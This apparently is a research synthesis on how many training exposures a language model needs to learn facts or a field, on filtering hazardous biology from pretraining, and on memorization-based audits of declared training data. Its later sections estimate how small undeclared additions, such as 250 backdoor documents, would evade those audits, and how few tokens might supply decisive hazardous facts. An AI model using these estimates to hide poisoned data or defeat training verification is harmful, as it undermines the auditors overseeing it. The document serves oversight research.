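Gaber and colleagues note that estimates from natural text imply much slower learning than experiments with invented facts. They suspect researchers have counted every mention of a person or thing as an exposure to every fact about it. If so, the counts from natural text are too high, and the experiments give the better estimate.

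The count also depends on language. Gaber and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yihong Liu and colleagues that traced facts in many languages through a model's checkpoints and found that recall depended mainly on how often the fact appeared in the language of the question. In their own experiment with English and Arabic, an exposure in one language helped the small model answer questions in the other about 1% as much, on average, as an exposure in the language of the question. In a 7-billion-weight model, the figure was about 6%. An auditor who added up exposures in all languages would overestimate what the model had learned in any one of them.

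### When thousands of exposures are not enough

The results so far suggest that a model needs about 100 to 1,000 exposures to learn a fact. But *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) reports cases in which a model had far more exposures and learned almost nothing.

In one experiment, researchers mixed invented biographies with web text and varied the share of biographies. They trained a model with 70 million weights on biographies of 320,000 people, then tested whether it could write out the exact date, place or employer. It scored below 1% when biographies were a quarter of the data or less. Its score rose to 7% when the share was 30%, 40% when the share was 40%, and 58% when the share was 45%. The curve was much the same across three random seeds.

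Gu and colleagues also tested whether longer training could make up for a smaller share of biographies. They kept the share at 20% and trained the 70-million-weight model for 16 times as long, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. It still scored close to zero. In the shorter run with a 40% share, about 400 exposures were enough for a score of 40%.

Gu and colleagues made an even more direct comparison using larger models, with 410 million weights. They trained each model on 32 billion tokens, always with 20% from biographies, but varied the number of people described, so that fewer people meant more exposures for each. The exposure counts below follow from the length of the run and a biography length of about 100 tokens.

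| People in the data | Exposures per person | Tokens between exposures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 50 | 640 million | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 80 | 400 million | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 89 | 360 million | 39.8% |

The score appears to count everyone in the original set of 1.28 million, including the people left out of training, so the last model probably learned about 70% of the facts it was trained on. The models went from learning almost nothing at 80 exposures to learning a great deal at 89. But when Gu and colleagues trained on all 1.28 million people for four times as long, the model still scored near zero after about 200 exposures to each person. Those exposures were 640 million tokens apart, as in the first row, so this model learned more from 89 frequent exposures than from 200 less frequent ones.

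Gu and colleagues explain the result by treating a model's capacity as limited. If a fact comes up in a fraction *f* of the training text, using one bit of capacity to store it lowers the average loss by about *f*. The same bit could instead help the model predict ordinary text. If the loss on ordinary text falls with capacity *M* as *C* + *AM*^(−*α*), where *C*, *A* and *α* are constants, one more bit lowers it by *αAM*^(−*α*−1). A model that has trained long enough to make the best use of its capacity will store the fact only if *f* is larger than this. The threshold frequency is therefore proportional to 1/*M*^(*α*+1), so a larger model can learn rarer facts.

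This can happen even when the model has plenty of space. The facts about 320,000 people take up about 15 million bits, while a model with 70 million weights can store 140 million at 2 bits per weight. The model did not learn them because using the space to predict web text reduced its loss more. A developer would not avoid the problem by adding only a handful of facts, because the threshold applies to how often each fact appears.

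To test the prediction, Gu and colleagues trained models of different sizes on biographies repeated at very different frequencies, and measured the lowest frequency at which each model recalled 80% of the facts. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.15, close to the 1.28 that the theory predicted. They also used Wikipedia page views as a proxy for frequency, and found that larger Llama, Qwen and Gemma models answered questions about more obscure subjects.

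They ran most experiments only once per setting because of the cost, and the biographies they used were unusually uniform. They expect the jump to be less visible in real text collections, where some facts are easier to learn than others, but they argue that each individual fact still has a threshold.

### Whether model size reconciles the two

If a model must see a fact once every 400 million tokens to learn it, it needs 80 exposures in a training run of 32 billion tokens and 800 in a run of 320 billion. If it needs a fixed count of 80 instead, that number stays the same in the longer run. The experiments that found 250 documents enough to create a backdoor, regardless of the run's length, support a fixed count.

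Model size can explain part of the disagreement. The number of exposures needed is the threshold frequency times the number of training tokens. By the measured rule, the threshold frequency falls as *M*^(−1.15). If the developer also increases the training data in proportion to *M*, the number of exposures needed changes as *M*^(−0.15). A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, would need about 30% fewer exposures. The number would therefore look nearly constant even though learning depended on frequency.

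This fits the main runs of Souly and colleagues, at about 20 tokens per weight, but not their extra runs, which varied only the amount of data. A backdoor that produces gibberish takes little capacity to store, so it may not have to compete for capacity as a fact does. Gu and colleagues also trained for longer. Their standard run used 32 billion tokens, which is over 450 per weight for the 70-million-weight model, and their theory assumes a model that has trained long enough to divide up its capacity well. A model trained on only 20 tokens per weight may still be gaining from every exposure.

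Forgetting is another reason a fixed count is more plausible for short runs. In a short run, the model loses little of the gain from one exposure before the next, so the total gain depends mostly on the number of exposures. In a long run with widely spaced exposures, it depends on how often they come. A fixed count is also more plausible for inserted text that the model sees over a brief period, although the model may forget the fact before training ends.

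The difference is very large for models trained well beyond 20 tokens per weight. Gaber and colleagues' curve began to flatten at 300 exposures, which the rule above scales to roughly 190 for a model with 7 billion weights trained on 140 billion tokens. If the same model is trained on 10 trillion tokens, the figure stays at 190 if the required count is fixed, but rises to about 14,000 if the required frequency is fixed. This calculation combines two experiments that measured different things, so neither figure is a forecast. But an auditor who assumes the higher figure when a fixed count is closer to the truth would underestimate the effect of a small addition by a factor of about 70.

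### The range for one fact

The table lists the results for learning a single fact. They come from different models and tests, and a stricter test generally requires more exposures.

| Model size | Test | Exposures and result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion and 7 billion weights (Chang and colleagues) | Log probability of the right ending | A rise after 1; no test of generated answers |
| 360 million (Gaber and colleagues) | Multiple choice | Fast gains up to 300; level near 1,000 |
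| 170 million to 430 million (Christoph and colleagues) | Ranking possible answers | Even chance at about 110 to 840 counted sentences |
| 1 million to 500 million (Allen-Zhu and Li) | Bits stored, with no other text | Half of full capacity at 100; full capacity at 1,000 |
| 410 million (Gu and colleagues) | Exact answer | Success at 89 in a short run; failure at 200 in a longer one |
| 70 million (Gu and colleagues) | Exact answer | Partial success at 400; failure at 3,000 in a longer run |

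For models of a few hundred million weights, a reasonable estimate is roughly 100 to 1,000 exposures, if the model is tested by answering questions and the exposures are not too far apart. The number is closer to 100 for a multiple-choice test or a modest pass mark, and closer to 1,000 if the model must recall the fact reliably. A few dozen exposures may be enough to raise a multiple-choice score above chance. Even several thousand may not be enough if they are sparse and the training run is long.

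There is less evidence for larger models. Chang and colleagues found that a model with 7 billion weights gains more from each exposure than one with 1 billion, and Gu and colleagues' rule also implies that larger models can learn rarer facts. Both suggest that, with the same spacing, a large model would need no more exposures than a small one, and perhaps fewer. But none of these experiments measured how many exposures a model with tens or hundreds of billions of weights needs before it can answer a question about an inserted fact.

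## How much text teaches a whole field of knowledge

Multiplying the exposures needed for one fact by the number of facts in a field gives only a rough estimate of how much text a model needs to learn the field. Knowing a field also means combining its facts, and a model can learn two related facts without connecting them. Researchers have therefore studied whole fields, either by removing a field's text from pretraining or by teaching a trained model a subject it did not know.

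### Removing a field from pretraining

The most thorough removal experiment, *Deep Ignorance*, dealt with biology related to biological weapons. It used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the subject and kept 6,178 of those terms as a blocklist. Its strong filter removed every document that contained at least two blocklisted terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main pretraining data and 9.36% of those used for annealing, a shorter final stage with more scientific text. A weaker filter passed the flagged documents to a classifier and removed 4.96% of the annealing documents.

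Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 500 billion tokens of pretraining data and 50 billion of annealing data. For the models trained on filtered data, a little of the text was repeated so that every model trained on the same amount.

To measure what the models knew, the team used WMDP-Bio, a public test of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, and three other models all answered the same 405 questions correctly from the answer choices alone, so the team removed those questions. They also made a harder version that never shows the model the four answers together and checks which one it assigns the highest probability. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

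| Filter | Multiple choice, 868 questions | Answers scored separately | MMLU, a general knowledge test | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Strong, then weaker for annealing | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of that remaining lead may be real knowledge, from hazardous text the filter missed or from ordinary biology, and some is probably test-taking skill. In another experiment, the team trained models on deliberately false documents about the subject to make them more ignorant, but the filtered models' scores often went up. The team suspects that the false documents made the models familiar enough with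 biological language to exploit patterns in the questions. A gain of a few points on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the subject.

The unfiltered model also fell short of expert knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size that Meta trained on far more text, scored higher, with 64.6% on the same 868 questions.

The paper does not give the amount of hazardous text in the original data, but the amount its filters removed allows a rough estimate. One version of the filter removed only documents the classifier rated at least 50% likely to be hazardous. These made up 0.94% of the pretraining documents, or about 5 billion tokens if they were of average length. By the same calculation, the strong filter removed about 42 billion tokens, but roughly half of the documents the blocklist flagged in tests were harmless. The unfiltered model therefore probably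 learned its modest amount of hazardous biology from at least several billion tokens.

### Teaching the field back

The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 papers from the field. The full run took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, with each paper shown twice. The filtered models resisted throughout, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after pretraining. The team points out that such tests give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. The filtered models could still answer questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

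300 million tokens of hazardous text could still have an effect if a developer left them in the pretraining data, because fine-tuning differs from pretraining in several ways that affect learning. The fine-tuning learning rate was a fifteenth of the peak rate in pretraining. Each step also processed much less text, so all 10,000 fine-tuning steps covered only as much as 73 steps of pretraining. The fine-tuning text was all scientific papers, whereas pretraining data can present the same facts in lectures, news articles and exam questions. The filter had also removed a lot of harmless biology, which might have helped the models understand the papers.

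It is unclear whether these differences make fine-tuning more or less effective than pretraining. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, with and without its biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the text, or about 137 million tokens. When they fine-tuned the filtered model on a mixture that was half biology, its loss on biology matched the unfiltered model's after 85 million biology tokens. By this measure, biology text was at least as effective per token in fine-tuning as in pretraining. But a model can also reduce its loss by picking up the vocabulary and style of encyclopedia articles, without learning many facts.

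In this experiment, the model needed a bit more than half as much text to relearn the subject as the filter removed. If the same were true of the larger models in *Deep Ignorance*, they would have needed billions of tokens, and their resistance to 305 million would not be surprising. This is a guess based on one small model, but it suggests that the 300 million figure partly reflects how much text the filter removed.

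### Text that a filter leaves behind

An undeclared addition is more like the text that a filter misses, because the model sees both during pretraining. In tests, the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents. If it did as well on the pretraining data, and that data held about 5 billion hazardous tokens, roughly 100 million would have remained. The resulting model still scored no better than guessing on the harder test. But the documents used to test the blocklist were mostly scientific papers or rewritten versions of them, so it may have missed a larger share of hazardous documents from the web.

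Shilov and colleagues varied the share of unwanted text that a filter missed. They trained models with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, and treated Spanish as the subject to exclude. When the filter missed even a small percentage of the 718 million tokens of Spanish stories, the model's loss on Spanish fell quickly. A language is probably an extreme case, because its common words and grammar appear in almost every sentence, while most of the facts in a science appear in only a few documents.

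They also tested a method that limits what a model learns from text that the labelling missed. During training, text labelled as Spanish could change only a small set of weights, which they erased afterwards. Unlabelled Spanish text also mainly affected those weights. A model trained this way on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The same amount of unlabelled text can therefore have very different effects depending on the training method, so an auditor would need to know which method the developer used.

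Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied a more realistic kind of leftover text. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. One filter removed whole documents, and another removed only the medical tokens. The document filter classed 18% of documents as medical, but about 77% contained at least one medical token, so many short medical passages remained in documents about other things.

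After document filtering, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. Training data grew in proportion to model size in these experiments, so a thirtieth of the compute means a model about 5.5 times smaller, trained on about 5.5 times less text. Replacing every token that a classifier labelled medical with a placeholder reduced the equivalent compute to less than a seven-thousandth. The scattered medical passages thus made a large difference to how well the model predicted medical text, but much less difference to exam results, since models trained with either filter scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

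Two of their experiments come closest to showing how a model's remaining ability depends on the amount of medical text left in its training data. In the first, they flipped the classifier's labels at random, which left more medical text in the data and also removed more harmless text. The filter's effect, measured in compute, fell as a power law in the error rate, so the first few errors weakened the filter most. Even without these added errors, their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. In the second experiment, they started filtering only after 40% of training was over, which made the filter about ten times less effective.

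These results, like those from the Spanish stories, suggest that the first small amounts of text on a subject affect loss the most. They do not show how much text it takes to make a model useful to someone, because a model can become much better at predicting medical sentences long before it can pass a medical exam.

### How much text it takes to learn 265 books

Another way to measure how much text a model needs is to teach it something unfamiliar and harmless. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) used 265 articles and short books, ranging from journalism to science fiction and totaling 1.3 million tokens. They tested Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the texts, which it could not consult. It scored 39.5% before training on them.

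Further training on the books themselves made the score worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that repeating a narrow set of texts so much damaged the model's general command of English, and that the books expressed each fact in too few ways. Paraphrases worked somewhat better, but accuracy rose slowly, and the team stopped at 38 million tokens.

In their main method, GPT-4 listed the important people, places and concepts in each book, then wrote new passages about how pairs and groups of three of these were related in that book. This turned 1.3 million tokens into 455 million, or about 350 for each original token. Training on these passages raised the score to 56.2%, and each tenfold increase in text added roughly the same number of points. The original model scored 60.4% when it could search the books while answering.

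The gain of 16.7 points is about 770 more correct answers, or one for every 590,000 tokens of new text. In Gaber and colleagues' experiment with invented facts, a small model could learn one fact reliably from 20,000 tokens. Much of the gap probably arises because the passages contained a great deal that the questions didn't cover, and many questions required understanding a whole story.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the model in the same experiment went through the 455 million tokens twice, with some ordinary web text mixed in so that it would not lose what it had learned before. The two passes took about 41 hours on a single machine with eight H100 chips.

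### Why connections take so much text

Yang and colleagues explain the need for so much text with a simple mathematical model. A subject consists of *V* concepts, and the source texts directly state some of the links between them. In training, the language model learns only the links that a text states. If one passage links A to B and another links B to C, it learns both links but not the one from A to C. Each new passage is produced by picking two concepts at random, following a chain of known links from one to the other if there is one, and stating the result.

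Suppose a subject has 1,000 concepts, and the books link each one directly to two others on average. The books then state only 0.2% of all possible links, but a reader could work out about 63% by following chains of links. Almost all the links that follow from the books are therefore missing from their text. The share a reader could work out is about (1 − *ρ*)², where *λ* is the average number of direct links per concept and *ρ* is the smallest solution of *ρ* = *e*^(*λ*(*ρ* − 1)), which is about 0.20 when *λ* = 2.

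After *t* new passages, the share of links the model knows is approximately

*p* + *C*(1 − Σ *μ*(*k*)(1 − *a*ₖ)^*t*)

Here *p* is the share the books state directly, *C* is the share that can be worked out, and *μ*(*k*) is the fraction of those links that the model learns at rate *a*ₖ. Links that lie on many chains come up often, so the model learns them early. It takes longer and longer to learn the others, so accuracy rises steadily only when the amount of text is multiplied, and eventually levels off. The formula closely fits the measured scores up to 455 million tokens.

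Models can connect some facts by themselves, so the assumption that they never do is too strong. After training, the model could compare two articles by the same author even though no passage had discussed them together. A model better at making such connections would need fewer passages that state them explicitly.

The books are also a much smaller subject than medicine or law. Yang and colleagues list earlier projects that further trained general models on a whole field. These used 15 to 47 billion tokens for medicine, 30 billion or more for law, and 50 billion or more for mathematics. The developers wanted the best model they could get and had no reason to look for the smallest sufficient amount, so these figures are not minimums. But they fit the estimate that several billion tokens gave the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* only modest knowledge of its subject.

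The available evidence suggests that a model with several billion weights needs hundreds of millions of tokens to learn a small, unfamiliar body of knowledge, and billions to learn a broad field. Even 455 million tokens is more than a thousand times the text in the 250 documents that created a backdoor. It is also nearly as much as one segment of the GPT-2 training run that Choi and colleagues used to test their audit.

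### What could lower the figure

Larger models may need less text. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion weights, in the sense that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened. The larger filtered models still predicted medical text better than the smaller ones did. They also needed less fine-tuning, relative to the compute used for pretraining, to catch up with unfiltered models. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering could help less in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous capability from a few samples that the filter misses. Shilov and colleagues, whose experiments stopped at 254 million weights, share this concern. Neither paper tested models large enough to show whether this would happen, or at what size.

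A model can also learn part of a hazardous field from permitted text. GPT-2 learned basic French from documents selected to be in English, because some of them quoted a sentence or two of French. Rathi and Radford cite this as a reason to filter tokens instead of whole documents. A hazardous branch of biology overlaps far more with ordinary biology than French does with English. A model that already knows ordinary biology has the vocabulary and background, so it may need much less text to learn the hazardous branch than a model needs to learn 265 unfamiliar books.

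A broad filter removes lawful background knowledge along with the hazardous text, so an undeclared addition to the training data has a lot to replace. This is a problem for developers who want to keep their models useful, because a narrower filter preserves more useful knowledge but leaves less for an addition to supply.

### A few decisive facts

In an extreme case, a model might have learned 990 of a field's 1,000 facts from permitted text and need only the other ten to gain some practical ability. Those ten would matter more than ten chosen at random, because learning them would give the model that ability.

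At 20,000 tokens per fact, as in Gaber and colleagues' experiment, the ten facts would take 200,000 tokens, less than half the text in the 250 backdoor documents. All 1,000 facts would take 20 million tokens at that rate, and teaching the model to connect them could take far more.

A general test of the field would probably not reveal the change. Suppose a model scores 34% on the 868 questions in *Deep Ignorance*, and those questions happen to cover all ten facts. The model would already have guessed three or four of them correctly, so learning all ten would raise its score by about 0.8 points, which is about half the standard error of 1.6 points. To detect the change, an auditor would have to ask about those particular facts, which means knowing in advance which ones matter.

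Ten facts may also not be enough. WMDP-Bio tests what a model knows, and *Deep Ignorance* notes that causing real harm may require other abilities, such as interpreting images or using tools. The estimate of hundreds of millions of tokens or more applies to tasks that depend on a broad understanding of a field, but a thousandth of that could be enough for a task that depends on a short list of missing facts. Only someone who knows the hazardous subject well can judge which kind a particular task is.

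## What the memorization test on checkpoints measures and misses

Whether a developer could add any of these amounts unnoticed depends on the checks an auditor runs. Choi and colleagues designed their memorization test to use little enough compute that an auditor could run it on every segment. They mainly wanted to catch developers who fabricate checkpoints instead of training on the declared data, but the test can also reveal that a developer skipped part of those data. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed it among the safeguards for verifying declared training, alongside rerunning the training between randomly chosen pairs of checkpoints.

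### Why recent text has a lower loss

A model has lower loss on text it recently trained on, but this advantage shrinks as training moves on to other text. If the transcript is true, the advantage on each segment's text should therefore be largest at the checkpoint saved at the end of that segment.

To measure the advantage, the auditor needs validation data, which is unseen text of the same kind. In the protocol Choi and colleagues propose, the developer uses a public formula to compute an order from the data, shuffles the data into that order, and sets aside the last documents. Changing a single bit of one document produces a completely different order, so the developer has very little control over which documents are set aside or which segment a document falls into.

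The auditor then compares the loss on a document *d* with the loss on the validation data at the same checkpoint *W*:

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average validation loss at *W* − loss on *d* at *W*

A positive *M* means that the model predicts the document better than typical unseen text. But some documents are easy to predict anyway. A page of standard legal wording may have a positive *M* before the model has ever trained on it. The auditor therefore uses the *memorization delta*, which is the change in *M* over a segment:

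Δ*M*(*d*, *i*) = *M*(*d*, *W*ᵢ) − *M*(*d*, *W*ᵢ₋₁)

*W*ᵢ is the checkpoint at the end of segment *i*, and *W*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous checkpoint. For example, if the loss on a document falls from 3.40 to 3.30 over the segment while the average validation loss falls from 3.20 to 3.18, *M* rises from −0.20 to −0.12, so the memorization delta is 0.08. The model still predicts this document worse than typical unseen text, but it has improved more on the document than on unseen text, as one would expect if it had just trained on that document.

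Choi and colleagues calculated the average *M* of each segment's text at each checkpoint of their GPT-2 run. Every segment scored highest at the checkpoint immediately after it. The pattern disappeared when they grouped the same data in a different random order, so it came from the training order. It also appeared in a run that went through the data twice, with a new order the second time.

In most segments, the majority of documents had a memorization delta above the median, so the averages do not depend on a few heavily memorized documents. An auditor can therefore work from a small random sample. Choi and colleagues usually used 1% of each segment.

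### Catching invented checkpoints

The simplest use of the memorization delta is to check that a checkpoint matches the text declared for it. The auditor draws documents from the declared segment and counts how many have a delta above the median for the training data as a whole. If the checkpoint had no special connection to the segment, each document would have an even chance of being above the median. A count of 60 or more out of 100 would then happen about 3% of the time, and 600 or more out of 1,000 less than once in a billion.

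This makes it hard to pass off invented checkpoints as real. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues joined the first half of one GPT-2 run to the second half of another. The later checkpoints showed the usual advantage on their own segments, but none of the fainter, longer-lasting advantage on text from before the join. In another experiment, they filled a gap between two real checkpoints with weighted averages of them. The validation loss looked normal throughout, but a 1% sample was enough to show that the averaged checkpoints lacked the pattern real training produces.

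Traces of training order have also revealed a probable error in a public model's documentation. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether finished models assign higher probabilities to text from later in training. One Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights was documented as trained on a version of its dataset without duplicates. They found that its probabilities instead followed the order of the version with duplicates, with a correlation so strong that it would occur by chance about once in 10⁶⁰ tries. Nobody had accused the developer of hiding anything, but the example shows that a tester who has both versions of the data can use such a test to detect a false statement about training data.

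### Estimating how much declared text the developer skipped

A developer might produce genuine checkpoints but train on only part of the declared text. That would lower the average memorization delta, but an auditor who saw only the average could not easily tell whether the developer had skipped documents or the model had memorized all of them weakly. Choi and colleagues therefore look at the documents with the lowest deltas.

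The auditor ranks the validation documents by their memorization delta and sets a cut-off that a chosen share of them, say 10%, fall below. The auditor then finds the share of declared documents that fall below the same cut-off, which Choi and colleagues call the *fraction below quantile*, or FBQ. A document the model has just trained on should rarely fall that low. A document the developer skipped is as new to the model as the validation documents, so it should fall below the cut-off about 10% of the time.

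If the developer skipped a share *κ* of the segment, the declared documents are a mixture of the two kinds:

FBQ(declared) = (1 − *κ*) × FBQ(trained on) + *κ* × FBQ(validation)

The first term on the right cannot be negative, so FBQ(declared) must be at least *κ* × FBQ(validation). Dividing by FBQ(validation) gives an upper limit on the skipped share, which Choi and colleagues call *λ*:

*λ* = FBQ(declared) / FBQ(validation) ≥ *κ*

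Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of validation documents and 0.4% of the documents the developer trained on fall below the cut-off. If the developer trained on the whole segment as declared, *λ* is 0.4/10, or 0.04. If the developer skipped 5% of the segment, the share of its documents below the cut-off becomes 0.95 × 0.4% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.88%, and *λ* rises to 0.088. The table gives the same calculation for other skipped shares.

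| Share of the segment skipped | Declared documents below the cut-off | *λ* |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40% | 0.040 |
| 1% | 0.50% | 0.050 |
| 5% | 0.88% | 0.088 |
| 50% | 5.20% | 0.520 |
| 95% | 9.52% | 0.952 |

Even an honestly trained segment has a *λ* above zero, because a few of its documents will always have low deltas. An auditor who sees a *λ* of 0.04 can therefore conclude only that the developer skipped at most about 4% of the segment. To conclude more, the auditor would have to know what *λ* honest training would have given. Low deltas in honestly trained documents are also why the cut-off should be well below the median. Many of these documents would fall below a cut-off at the median, making the upper limit on the skipped share too loose to be useful.

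The formula assumes that the skipped documents are a random sample of the segment and that skipping them doesn't move the cut-off. Choi and colleagues point out that *λ* would still be an upper limit without the second assumption. A more serious problem is that the skipped documents may not fall below the cut-off at the same rate as the validation documents. If only 9% of them do, and almost none of the honestly trained documents do, then skipping 5% of a segment gives a *λ* of about 0.045. In the GPT-2 experiments, *λ* was sometimes lower than the true share of skipped documents. It is therefore better to treat *λ* as an estimate of the upper limit than as a guarantee.

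### What the experiments found

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 on segments after leaving out 0%, 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared text. They computed *λ* from 1% of the data, with 20 random seeds. *λ* was close to zero for the complete segments and consistently higher for the others, including those with only 5% missing. With half of the text missing, the memorization deltas formed two separate humps, one for the documents the model had trained on and one for those it had not.

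A high *λ* does not prove that the developer skipped anything, because it is only an upper limit. Choi and colleagues recommend using it to decide which segments to retrain. They leave the alarm level to the auditor, who has to weigh catching small omissions against the cost of retraining. The experiments show a clear difference between 0% and 5% under the conditions tested, but they do not give a detection threshold at a stated false-alarm rate.

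The test takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any retraining. For each segment, the auditor computes the loss on 1% of the declared text at two checkpoints, on an equally large sample from the whole of training, and on a sample of validation data. That is four computations on 1% of the data. Computing a loss takes about a third as much compute as training on the same text, so the total is 4 × 1% / 3.

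Choi and colleagues also ran the test on published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. They reported that *λ* gave a tight limit for the two larger models, as it did for GPT-2, but not for the smallest. The memorization effect in the smallest model also weakened as training went on. Over its last 18 checkpoints, the deltas of recently trained text and validation text overlapped so closely that a small sample was often not enough to match a segment with its checkpoint. In the model with 1 billion weights, the effect was still clear at the end of training, even in a sample of 0.1%.

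### When the signal is weak

The effect is clearer in larger models, which Choi and colleagues find encouraging because auditors would care most about those models. But all the Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, or about 4,300 tokens per weight for the smallest model and 300 for the one with 1 billion weights. The effect may therefore be weaker in the smallest model because it trained on so much text for its size.

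*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) provides some evidence for this explanation. The paper took finished models with 111 million to 3.9 billion weights and measured their loss on each batch of their training data, in order. A dip in the resulting curve shows which part of training the finished model retains best. The dip was about as deep in large models as in small ones when both had trained on the same number of tokens per weight, and it became shallower as that number rose. A model with 8 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens sees 1,250 tokens per weight, so its size alone is no reason to expect a strong signal. However, the paper measured only the final weights, and nobody seems to have repeated the checkpoint test on a model trained on that many tokens per weight.

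Their results also help explain why the signal fades late in training. Developers usually lower the learning rate as training proceeds, so each batch changes the weights less. When Bergsma and colleagues lowered it to zero, the finished models retained the last batches less well than slightly earlier ones. In the GPT-2 run of Choi and colleagues, the learning rate fell only to a tenth of its peak. The signal should therefore be weaker in the last segments of a run whose learning rate goes to zero. An auditor might particularly want to check those segments because the model has the least time to forget them, although the small weight changes should also limit what it learns from them.

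The time between checkpoints also matters. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes an experiment that tracked a model's loss on individual batches after training on them. The loss was lowest about 25 steps after the model saw the batch, then gradually rose to the level of a model that had never seen it. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the model sees a document in the middle of a segment 500 steps before the developer saves the weights. The test still works because it combines small differences over thousands of documents.

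Older traces can persist, but finding them takes even more text. Kuditipudi and colleagues found an association between training order and probability in Pythia and OLMo models with 1 billion to 12 billion weights, but the correlation was usually only between 0.001 and 0.1. One OLMo model still showed traces of the order of its first pass through the data after training on another 544 billion tokens. Detecting them took 64 million tokens of test text, or about a million passages. Such traces can support a conclusion about a large body of text but provide very little evidence about any one document.

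### Text the auditor does not have

All of these calculations require a document's text, which the auditor does not have for undeclared additions. Those documents will not appear in the plot, even if they have the largest memorization deltas in the segment.

The declared documents also look normal on the test, because the developer did train on them. Choi and colleagues showed this by adding undeclared text to the first, tenth or last segment of the GPT-2 run. In some runs they added 50% more text of the same kind as the declared data, and in others 5% more text from GitHub, a code-hosting site. They repeated each experiment with four random seeds. The memorization test results on a 1% sample looked the same as for an honest run, although the additions left other signs in the weights.

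Half of a segment in this run is about 246 million tokens, nearly 600 times the text in the 250 backdoor documents of Souly and colleagues. The 5% additions came to about 25 million tokens. A larger sample would not have helped, because a sample of declared text contains none of the added text. The memorization test therefore cannot detect an addition of any size that leaves the declared data in place.

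Choi and colleagues say that their method "does not address small-scale data additions" and therefore cannot yet detect problems such as copyright violations and backdoors. This limitation applies to all their checks, including those that compare weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the same limitation among its unsolved problems and gives small amounts of harmful data as the example.

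Later work has confirmed the limit. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) compared the test of Choi and colleagues with its own method on training runs with added, removed and swapped text. The paper found that the test could not reliably detect additions, because a model can memorize all of its declared data normally and still have trained on something else. In *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), deliberate alterations to a training run achieved their purpose in 86% of cases, both with no check and when the run had to pass a memorization test.

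An auditor can partly get around the limit by guessing what the missing text might be. An auditor who already has a collection of hazardous documents can measure the checkpoint's loss on them, but this doesn't test for documents outside the collection. It may also be possible to infer training text from the weights. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used the change in a model's weights to pick out likely training text from a large public collection, but only for fine-tuning, where a comparatively small amount of text accounts for the whole change. In a pretraining segment, an auditor would have to separate the effect of a few documents from that of hundreds of millions of declared tokens.

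### How coarsely *λ* measures a substitution

A substitution leaves some of the declared text unused, so *λ* should rise. The auditor can notice this without having any of the replacement text. But *λ* measures only what is missing. It would be the same if the developer had replaced the missing text with hazardous documents, replaced it with harmless ones, or trained on less text than it declared.

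The test is also coarse. The smallest omission Choi and colleagues tested was 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens. Any estimate of what a 1% sample could detect has to rest on assumptions. Suppose each document is a passage of 1,024 tokens, so that a segment contains 480,000 passages and the sample 4,800. With the invented rates from the table, if the developer skipped nothing, about 19 of the sampled passages would fall below the cut-off, and chance would typically change this number by four or five. An auditor who accepts a false alarm in 1% of such segments would set the alarm level at about 31 passages. The developer would have to skip about 4% of the segment, or 20 million tokens, for the count to reach that level nine times out of ten.

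The 250 backdoor documents total 420,000 tokens, less than 0.1% of the segment. If the developer replaced only enough text to make room for them, the expected number of passages would rise from 19 to 19.4, and the auditor could not notice the difference.

If the auditor tested every passage in the segment instead of a sample, the detection threshold would fall to about 0.35%, or 1.7 million tokens, by the same calculation. This is still four times as much text as the 250 documents contain. Testing them all would also take two-thirds as much computing as retraining the segment, because the auditor would have to compute the loss on every passage at two checkpoints.

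Both estimates assume that the auditor knows exactly what fraction of honest passages falls below the cut-off, but this fraction depends on the model, the stage of training and the time between checkpoints. If *λ* for honest segments varied between 0.03 and 0.05, the auditor could not distinguish a 1% omission from that variation, however many passages they tested. The auditor could retrain a few segments honestly to find the normal range, but this would use some of the compute that the test is meant to save.

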